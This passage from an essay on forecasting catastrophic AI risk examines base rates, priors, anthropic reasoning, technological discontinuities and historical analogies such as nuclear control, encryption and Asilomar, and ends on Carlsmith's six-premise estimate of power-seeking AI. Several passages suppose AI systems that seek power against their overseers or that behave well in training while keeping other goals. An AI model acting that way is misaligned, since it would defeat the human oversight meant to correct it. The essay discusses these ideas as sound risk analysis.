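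Some of the averages combine quantities that aren't comparable. In the product class, the highest estimate is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and the lowest is the chance of dying from contaminated meat. A forecaster can learn almost nothing from a recall for a faulty seat belt about whether a machine could kill everyone.

Freitas-Groff's estimates for takeover are much higher, averaging about 16 or 26 percent depending on the method. For example, he estimates that governments and corporations control about 20 percent of the resources that individuals might otherwise have. It is hard to know what this means for AI. US government spending equals about 44 percent of the economy, but voters can replace the government, and he points out that people hand over resources to states more willingly than they might to an AI. This part also contains errors, such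 as an average for AI's future share of the economy (30.5 percent) that is below the lowest estimate he lists (34.3 percent).

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. The risk could still be above zero, just as a driver who has made five safe journeys could still crash. Statisticians estimate the risk in such cases by starting with a prior, a set of possible rates with a weight on each, and adjusting the weights to fit the record.

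Freitas-Groff used a standard choice called the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians write as Beta(0.5, 0.5). A forecaster who starts with a Beta(a, b) prior reasons as if there had already been *a* disasters and *b* safe outcomes. After *n* real cases and no disasters, the average estimate of the rate is

a ÷ (a + b + n)

With the Jeffreys prior, this becomes 0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

Freitas-Groff counted the cases in three ways. He first went through a timeline of inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. His published percentage corresponds to 81 inventions, since 0.5 ÷ 82 is 0.61 percent. He then grouped the inventions into distinct categories, which leaves nine cases and raises the estimate to 5 percent. Finally, he used the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks to estimate how many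 past technologies would have seemed equally threatening. That gives about seven cases and an estimate of 6.3 percent.

Another common prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely at the start. It changes the formula to 1 ÷ (n + 2), which roughly doubles the estimate for 81 inventions.

| How the cases are counted | Safe cases | Average with the Jeffreys prior | Average with the uniform prior | Rate above which so clean a record has less than a 1% chance |
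|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each invention** | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| **Each category** | 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| **Estimated from today's technologies** | About 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 49% |

Every row is based on the same history, which contains no extinctions. The largest average is about 18 times the smallest, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of prior and of how to group the inventions.

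A longer record doesn't remove the influence of the prior. Both priors in the table start from an average expectation of 50 percent, which is very high for an invention that merely seems threatening, so Freitas-Groff expects his estimates to be too high. Someone who started from 1 percent, and gave that estimate the same weight as the 50 percent in the Jeffreys prior, would get 0.01 ÷ 82, or about 0.012 percent. This is one-fiftieth of Freitas-Groff's figure, the same as the ratio between the two starting points, and it would still be one-fiftieth after a thousand safe inventions.

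The last column doesn't require a prior. If each invention had a chance *r* of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all 81 would be (1 − r)^81, which falls below 1 percent once *r* exceeds 5.5 percent. The fact that none of them caused extinction is therefore good evidence that threatening inventions don't usually carry a risk of 10 or 20 percent. But this result depends on counting 81 separate cases. With nine, even a rate of 30 percent would leave a 4 percent chance of survival.

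The calculation also counts an invention as safe if it hasn't caused extinction so far, but some inventions, such as nuclear weapons, still could. The estimate for AI depends on whether superhuman AI counts as one invention or thousands of separate systems. When Freitas-Groff treated every AI company, patent or publication as a new system with its own independent risk, his estimate rose by a factor of ten to a hundred. He says that assuming independence is unrealistic, because systems built in similar ways would probably fail in similar ways.

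For AI, the record of past inventions is more useful for testing general claims than for estimating the probability of catastrophe. It is evidence against the claim that frightening technologies usually come close to ending humanity, but much weaker evidence against the claim that most of them were never very dangerous and AI is an exception.

### Two kinds of average

If one reference class suggests a risk of 10 percent and another suggests 0.001 percent, their average (arithmetic mean) is about 5 percent. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1 percent. If the lower estimate shrinks further, the average stays near 5 percent, but the geometric mean keeps falling.

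Freitas-Groff calculated both, though his geometric mean is of odds rather than probabilities, which makes little difference when the chances are small. His overall figure for extinction within fifty years is 3.75 percent by the first method and 0.032 percent by the second, so the choice of method, which many readers would hardly notice, changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of the classes is right but doesn't know which. If the true risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.001 percent, the overall chance of disaster is about 5 percent. The geometric mean makes more sense when the estimates are all noisy measurements of one quantity and could be several times too high or too low. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest estimate.

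The classes for AI fit the first description better because they come from incompatible ideas of what AI is, such as a new species or a new car, and so aren't repeated measurements of the same thing. That favours the higher figure, but only if the weights express how likely each class is to be the right one. Freitas-Groff set the weights by judgment and invites readers to change them.

### Would anyone be left to see a different record?

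Anyone who looks back over history will find that humanity has survived, because nobody would be alive to record its extinction. Some researchers conclude that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed this argument for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Its title refers to the catastrophes that no observer could find in their own past.

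In their main example, Ćirković and colleagues suppose that an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and that humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and humans would survive on 50 of those. The other 500 would have no eruption. People would therefore remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50 percent is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier, and they conclude that people "should have no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

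Ćirković and colleagues use this to criticise a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. The argument is that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than any accelerator produces, and both are still there. They reply that observers would find themselves on an intact planet however dangerous such collisions were. They accept that evidence from elsewhere can reduce the problem. For instance, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, where an explosion wouldn't have killed the astronomers.

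Their article is mainly about natural hazards, but the same reasoning would undermine the record of inventions as evidence of safety. If that reasoning is right, 81 inventions without an extinction are no more reassuring than one.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the correction is a mistake because it leaves out what survival itself shows. A small example makes the point. Suppose there have been eleven periods with one eruption, which people survived, and someone wants to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Survivors have two pieces of evidence:

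- They got through all eleven periods. This is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone.
- Given that they survived, they find exactly one eruption. This is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, because survivors tend to come from places that were unusually quiet.

The combined evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1. Someone who tossed a biased coin eleven times and saw one head would have equally strong evidence for a 1 in 11 chance of heads, even though the tosses posed no danger to them. The ratio is the same because the two effects of survival cancel out. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues consider only the second effect.

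Thomas also compares two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. If an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, only Jill could have discovered it. But they know the same facts about Earth's history, so Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions, even though Jack could never have had other evidence.

Survivorship bias comes from how a sample is chosen. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100, none of them will have had a fatal heart attack, but the researcher learns nothing from this about their diet. If the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. Thomas thinks the survivorship argument doesn't show that humanity's record is like the first sample rather than the second.

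Thomas's reply relies on a premise that philosophers dispute, which is that Jill shouldn't reason as if she didn't yet know which person she is. If she did, she would be more likely to turn out to be Jill in a universe with few people than in one with many. Learning that she is Jill would then make her think it more likely that a disaster had kept the population small, which would change her estimate of the danger. Thomas holds instead that people should normally match their confidence to the chances they know about, a principle he develops in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). Otherwise, he argues, even an estimate of how often a coin lands heads could depend on how many people exist as a result of the toss.

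Thomas's argument about the volcano is the stronger one. If he is right, Freitas-Groff's estimate for inventions needs no correction for survivorship, but it is still weak because there are so few cases. Dangerous technology has a far shorter history than natural risks, and superhuman AI has no history at all. For natural risks, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that humanity would be a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years if the yearly extinction rate were 1 in 100 million than if it were 7 in 100,000. They worried that survivorship might distort this result, but Thomas argues that it needs no correction.

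### How often technologies make sudden jumps

Freitas-Groff noticed that megafauna died out at higher rates where humans appeared suddenly. Between 62 and 80 percent died out in the Americas and Australia, compared with 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. If the same pattern applies to AI, the risk depends partly on how abruptly AI improves. History can provide a base rate for sudden jumps in technology because, unlike human extinction, they have happened before.

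AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a trend that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years.

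The group called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged it a clear break from an established trend. Ten events met both conditions:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
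- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures

The survey provides several rates for these large, robust jumps, and they sound very different.

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| **Trends with at least one jump** | 32% |
| **Total progress that came from jumps, averaged across trends** | 14% |
| **New data points that were jumps, averaged across trends** | 1.4% |
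| **Jumps per trend per year** | 0.1% |

Jumps look common in the first row and rare in the last, so people can quote whichever row suits their argument. All four figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts worked from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and deliberately looked for trends that contained jumps. It therefore describes the results as a loose upper bound.

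The choice of trend curve can also determine whether progress looks like a sudden jump. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that reflects the accelerating growth in warship size (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

Grace also describes how gradual improvement can produce a jump. Early aeroplanes became faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then planes were far faster than ships, so the record speed roughly quadrupled at once. Anyone following the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted this jump. AI could cross a similar threshold if, for example, agents became reliable enough to run a whole research project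 without help. Nuclear weapons were different because they used a new source of energy. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

The survey includes two trends from AI, and neither contains a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that drew wide attention to modern machine learning in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though the researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with. Because both trends end by 2018, they are little help in predicting what AI will do after 2026.

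A forecaster could still use the general rate as a starting point. At 0.1 percent a year, a given trend has about a 1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in a decade. Across twenty independent measures of AI capability, the chance that at least one jumps in that decade is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. The forecaster would therefore expect most measures to change smoothly but would not rule out a jump in one of them.

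Smooth progress can still be very fast. AI Impacts compares each jump with the trend's past rate, so the steeper the trend, the larger a jump must be to count. Williams reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every three to four months. A century of progress at that pace is at least 300 doublings, and AI could overtake every human programmer long before a jump of that size. A low rate of jumps is therefore poor evidence that institutions will have time to adapt.

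A jump in progress does not imply a catastrophe, since humanity survived all ten jumps. A jump in AI would matter mainly because it could remove some of the early warnings that Kapoor and Narayanan expect, and because more jumps might follow. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, people who see a sudden advance should prepare for faster progress afterwards rather than assume a return to the old trend.

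## Testing an analogy with a single past technology

A base rate requires many past cases, but people who write about AI policy often argue from just one. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, give an example of how this can go wrong. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, it relied on the record of Milford Haven, a British port it considered the most comparable site. Stewart and Leschine pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

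The two ports may well have been very similar, but the officials were wrong to infer safety from a short record. They could have listed many more similarities without noticing this mistake.

### From similarities to causes

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out an analogy as a table with one column for each case. Each row shows how the cases are alike or different, and each column shows how the features of one case are connected, such as which cause the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* applies this to an argument by Thomas Reid, who suggested in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons. Reid was right about the similarities, but he did not explain how they would lead to life.

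Counting similarities can even give the wrong answer. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so someone might infer that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is cold, which makes it more like Antarctica than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But ancient Mars was more likely to have had life, because cold makes life harder.

Hesse required the shared features to be causally related to the outcome, and she rejected any analogy in which the two cases differed in an essential respect. Both conditions are slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted laboratory electricity. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points. And whether a difference is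 essential depends on what the analogy is supposed to show.

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, revised these conditions. He requires a clear causal, statistical or logical connection between the shared features and the outcome in the known case. He also requires that there be no known difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case.

English judges reasoned in a similar way after 1932, when the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But another court refused to apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.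 The courts looked at the reason for the rule, even though a crane resembles a lift much more than a bottle of ginger beer does.

The procedure that follows from this work has five steps:

1. Say which outcome the analogy is supposed to predict.
2. List what the two cases share, how they differ and what nobody knows.
3. Explain how the shared features produced the outcome in the earlier case.
4. Look for a difference that would prevent this in the new case.
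5. Decide how strong a conclusion the analogy supports.

The last step matters because an analogy can make an idea worth investigating without making it probable. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S shape, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain like morphine, and tests on animals and then on people proved him right. The curled tails were a good reason to run those tests, but not enough evidence for doctors to prescribe the drug.

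### Do analogies improve forecasts?

Green and Armstrong tested whether a fixed procedure helps experts forecast from analogies, and published the final results as *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). They chose eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a pay dispute between nurses and their employers, and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. They gave experts a short description of each conflict, disguising those that had already happened, and a list of three to six possible outcomes.

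Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matched each conflict's result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the most similar conflict as the forecast.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| **Choosing at random** | 28% |
| **Experts' unaided judgment** | 32% |
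| **Structured analogies, all experts** | 46% |
| **Experts who thought of one analogy** | 38% |
| **Experts who thought of two or more** | 56% |
| **Two or more, with direct experience of the closest** | 60% |

The rule was also more accurate than the experts who supplied the analogies. The experts' own forecasts, made after the exercise, were right 42 percent of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies, the forecast was right 25 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the rule.

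The results are promising, but the 60 percent figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and the researchers didn't assign experts to the methods at random. Another 44 forecasts came from experts who were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any. Green and Armstrong counted these as unaided judgment. Counting them with the analogies instead would reduce the method's accuracy from 46 to roughly 42 percent, which is still better than unaided judgment.

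*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, cites later research in which structured analogies and group discussion improved forecast accuracy by about 50 percent over unstructured methods. Group discussion alone improved accuracy by 54 percent in that research, so the analogies may have contributed little. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration.

A fixed procedure also can't guarantee a fair description of the past. In later work on warnings about global warming, Green and Armstrong treated Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* only as the cause of the ban on the pesticide DDT. Even a critic who thought the ban went too far could credit the book with raising public awareness of environmental damage.

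The experiments support asking people for several analogies to AI that they know at first hand. A diplomat who has negotiated arms treaties could provide such analogies for a question about an AI treaty. But nobody has tried to control a machine more capable than humans, so on the central question about alignment even the best-informed expert would have to use second-hand or distant cases.

### Nuclear weapons and the search for AI's uranium

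*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. It proposes an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check what countries do with nuclear material. Both papers conclude from the nuclear case that governments can limit a dangerous technology by controlling one scarce input.

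Uranium suits this approach because only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the type that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a weapon typically needs about 90 percent. Raising the proportion takes a large plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium also works, but making it requires a reactor. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA account for their nuclear material.

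In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that enforcing these limits also took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. They think the system was at least somewhat enforceable because it is hard to build nuclear weapons without enriched uranium. But the scarcity of enriched uranium is only part of the reason so few countries have these weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build them but chose not to, partly because the United States had promised to defend both countries. Controls on chips would not give countries that incentive.

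Two parts of an AI system might correspond to uranium: the chips developers use to train it, and the model weights, which are the numerical parameters that training produces.

| What made control possible | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard to produce** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but easy to copy |
| **Detectable** | Yes, from radiation and large plants | Only in large numbers | Hardly |
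| **Easy to count** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Every new weapon or copy needs more of it** | Yes | Only to run it | No |
| **The amount needed stays about the same** | Roughly | No, better methods reduce it | Not applicable |

Chips resemble uranium in several important ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the parallels genuine because both are expensive and countable, and both come from a concentrated supply chain. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that computing power has a correlation of over 95 percent with a model's performance on standard benchmarks, and compares this to more nuclear material producing a bigger explosion. Baker (2023), one of the works Hatz reviewed, concludes that verifying limits on AI might be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided that inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

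Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. This is true of existing AI but less clearly true of the next and most capable model, whose developer still needs a great many chips. The analogy's biggest weakness is that a trained model is a file. A country that has made one bomb needs more uranium for the next, but someone who steals or downloads a model can copy it at almost no cost. Running the copies takes chips, though far fewer than training.

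Better methods also make controlling chips less effective. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that they may greatly reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI. If the requirement halved every year, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take only about 3,000 five years later, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Chips can therefore serve as a control point like uranium for a while, at the stage of training new models, but model weights can't.

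Inspectors who could find every chip would still need to know what a treaty forbade. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value is a matter of degree, while a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't. Hatz describes a lesson that Hickey (2024) drew from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up an entire class of missile. Hickey argues that a similar agreement on AI would require developers to make permitted systems easier to distinguish from restricted ones.

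Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology only in its consequences, since failures of either could be catastrophic and irreversible. This is a reason to take AI seriously, but it doesn't suggest how to control it. Nuclear governance is also about who obtains the technology. A country could obey every limit on chips and still train a system that pursued the wrong goals, so success in controlling uranium is not evidence that anyone can align AI.

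### Encryption and bomb-making instructions

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software somewhat like a weapon. Officials worried that criminals would use it to hide messages from the police. They imposed export controls, proposed built-in access for the government and criminally investigated Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

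The law on bomb-making instructions developed in a similar way. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments shouldn't respond to a new technology with extraordinary restrictions by default. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) discusses the same history but advises caution about copying the approach to encryption if AI turns out to be widely accessible and very dangerous.

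The history of encryption is good evidence that controls on a widely released AI model would fail, but much weaker evidence that their failure would be harmless. The government struggled to contain encryption because programs are easy to copy, and model weights are also easy to copy. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and police could still follow suspects or search their computers. A model that helped people carry out attacks would make its users more dangerous, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the failure of AI controls would be harmless.

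AI differs from online bomb-making instructions in a similar way. A web page can't correct a reader's mistakes or carry out any of the steps, but an AI agent might do both. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a case that supports the opposite conclusion. After the invention of dynamite, widespread terrorism helped lead to an expansion of FBI surveillance, which Americans accepted. An author could make history seem to support either policy by discussing only encryption or only dynamite.

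### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked researchers to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab.

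The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976, and laboratories that broke them could lose their federal grants. The agency relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as evidence suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. Genetic engineering soon provided human insulin to treat diabetes, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the early experiments.

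Vermeer suggests that governance like that of genetic engineering might suit AI that is accessible but could pose great risks. Admirers of Asilomar see it as proof that scientists can pause, set rules for themselves and then carry on safely.

The precautions may have prevented a disaster, or the experiments might have been harmless without them. The second explanation must be at least partly right, because researchers continued safely after the agency relaxed the rules. This is the analogy's greatest weakness, because if advanced AI is much more dangerous than those bacteria were, the case provides little evidence that similar rules would be enough.

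The case is better evidence that researchers will accept limits before an accident happens. But the agency had power over researchers that AI regulators lack, because it paid for much of their work. Companies pay for most of the training of the largest AI models, so no public body can stop them by withdrawing a grant. Legislators would need other means of control, such as licences or liability.

### Why biological risk can mislead

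AI is also often compared to pathogens, since both might spread beyond anyone's control. The risk researcher David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, whereas AI could also do harm through computers, infrastructure, markets, courts and politics, few of which have comparable defences.

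Manheim also points to the institutions that deal with disease. Laboratories have safety standards, doctors know which illnesses to report and to whom, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Laboratory researchers tend to follow the precautions because an accident could infect them first. AI had few settled equivalents when Manheim wrote, and many AI researchers opposed such measures. The difference in what pathogens and AI can attack is harder to change than these differences, some of which are already shrinking. The European Union and California now require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents.

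One commenter answered that it makes no sense to ask whether the differences outweigh the similarities in general. Two people might be nearly identical for the purposes of a lecture on the heart but very different for a conversation about films. A difference between AI and pathogens matters only if it undermines the particular point someone is making. This agrees with Bartha's test. Manheim himself accepts some narrow comparisons, such as citing Covid-19 to show that people should respond early to exponential growth, but he objects to the general claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

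### How a comparison can shape the law

Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. They describe what AI is (a brain or an alien, for example), how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or what side effects it has. Each draws attention to particular policies. People who think of AI as a product, for instance, will turn to product safety law, which may not cover dangers that arise during development, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

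Maas also describes how the choice of comparison has affected the law. In the mid-2000s, US judges tended to compare search engines with newspapers. One example is a case brought by Christopher Langdon, who ran websites that criticised officials in North Carolina and the Chinese government. After Google refused to run his advertisements, he asked a federal court to order it to run them and to rank his sites fairly.

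In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers that attacked a political candidate to print the candidate's reply. It reasoned that choosing what to print is part of an editor's freedom of speech. In 2007 the court hearing Langdon's case applied this reasoning to search engines and rejected his demands. If the judge had compared Google with a telephone company, which generally has to carry everyone's calls, Langdon would have had a stronger argument.

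The law protects newspapers because editors express their own judgment in choosing what to publish. Google's engineers also make judgments when they design a ranking system, but no editor reads each page and decides whether to include it. Under Bartha's test, the two sides could have disagreed about whether this difference matters. The answer depends on which part of an editor's work the law is meant to protect.

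The case doesn't prove that the analogy decided the outcome, since judges can choose an analogy to suit a conclusion they already favour. A 2011 experiment that Maas cites gives more direct evidence. People who read crime described as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read it described as a "virus". But most people in both groups still preferred policing, so the wording changed some answers but not the majority preference.

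Similar choices now affect AI companies. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what their users post. Companies that run chatbots might receive some of this protection if courts treat chatbots like search engines, but they could be liable for false and harmful answers if courts treat those answers as the companies' own content.

Even a precise legal definition can become outdated as technology changes. Maas gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which defined "high-performance computers" by thresholds that did not adequately account for how fast computers were improving. A limit on AI chips modelled on uranium controls could become outdated in the same way.

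### Aliens, chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Many of the best-known comparisons for AI don't involve technology. Stuart Russell, for example, has said that creating superhuman machines is a little like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, has compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that may be charming when young but attack its owner as an adult. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people mistake analogies like these for models of AI, though nobody has built such models.

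Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee for her analogy and not a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that a friendly system could become dangerous, but not that this is likely. He makes a similar objection to comparisons with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced people who often choose not to. Someone could equally compare training an AI to how one person learns over a lifetime. Barnett thinks analogies are useful for explaining or illustrating an idea. But he says people who use them as evidence should look for every relevant case, as they would when calculating a base rate, and not only those that suit their conclusion.

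Several readers replied that nobody can reason about something new without analogies. One pointed out that Barnett relied on them too. He had predicted that AI systems would fit into human society because people would train them on human culture and shape them to do human jobs. He called this a simple extension of existing trends but gave no detailed model to support it. A commenter on Manheim's post said that even someone who hears that AI runs on computer chips will think of other things that run on chips, some of them misleading.

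The replies show that people can't avoid analogies, but Barnett's complaint about how they choose them still applies to both pessimists and optimists. Yudkowsky and Soares write about the space probes that failed, while Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise the internet worms that engineers learned to stop. Pessimists readily explain why AI is unlike a toaster or Google Maps, and optimists readily explain why it is unlike an alien. One reader suggested presenting every analogy with a plausible rival and explaining why AI is closer to one than to the other.

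Comparing AI to a pet chimpanzee and a golden retriever raises the useful question of whether training changes a system's goals or only its visible behaviour. A pet chimpanzee becomes dangerous because it inherits its strength and instincts, and an owner's kindness does little to change them. Retrievers are gentle largely because breeders selected gentle dogs for many generations. AI training resembles breeding in that developers keep adjusting the system itself until it behaves as they want. But they select for the behaviour they can observe, and a system could behave well during training for reasons that would not keep it friendly later. Studying either animal won't answer this question, but researchers can look for evidence in the AI systems themselves.

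## Checking an argument from how AI works

People who think no past case is close enough to advanced AI have to judge arguments about how such systems would behave. This is easier when an argument is split into separate claims, each with a probability, because readers can then find the claim they reject. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, sets out the case for catastrophe in this way.

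He starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system that makes plans and understands its situation would have a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, whether its goal was to cure a disease or to win at chess. A system that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

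### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith asks how likely it is that this leads to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| **2.** They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
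| **3.** Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| **4.** Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| **5.** This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **6.** That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

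The result is about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, in a note that gives only the new total. He never claimed much precision, and said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

He gave the third premise 40 percent. He thought faults could easily stay hidden, because developers select systems by their behaviour and don't directly control or understand their objectives. But he also thought that fifty years was a long time to make progress, that ordinary testing would reveal many problems, and that companies would hesitate to release a system they couldn't trust. He doubted the fourth premise partly because he expected smaller failures to alarm people first. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is far from the end of human control. By one estimate he cited, Covid-19 cost the United States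 alone about $16 trillion.

Dividing an argument into separate premises makes it easier to see where people disagree. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the probabilities that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, gave each premise when the company Good Judgment asked them. They gave the first three premises 80, 90 and 58 percent, all higher than Carlsmith's own figures, but gave the last three only 25, 5 and 40 percent. They thought dangerous AI was likely and hard to align, but they expected people to contain the failures. Their disagreement with Carlsmith on the sixth premise is mostly about values, since that premise concerns how bad a world run by AI would be.

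### Premises that events have overtaken

The second premise is no longer in doubt. Carlsmith gave it an 80 percent chance of being true. His main reason for doubt was that companies might do most work with collections of narrow systems that don't plan, but by 2026 they were selling agents that plan as ordinary products.

The first premise is also close to settled. Scientific research is one of Carlsmith's examples of a task that brings power. Williams cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Claude, which shows how far AI has advanced in research. A critic could say that today's systems don't yet understand power well enough to meet the definition, but the premise only has to become true by 2070.

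If both premises are certain and the other four keep their original figures, the product is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9 percent

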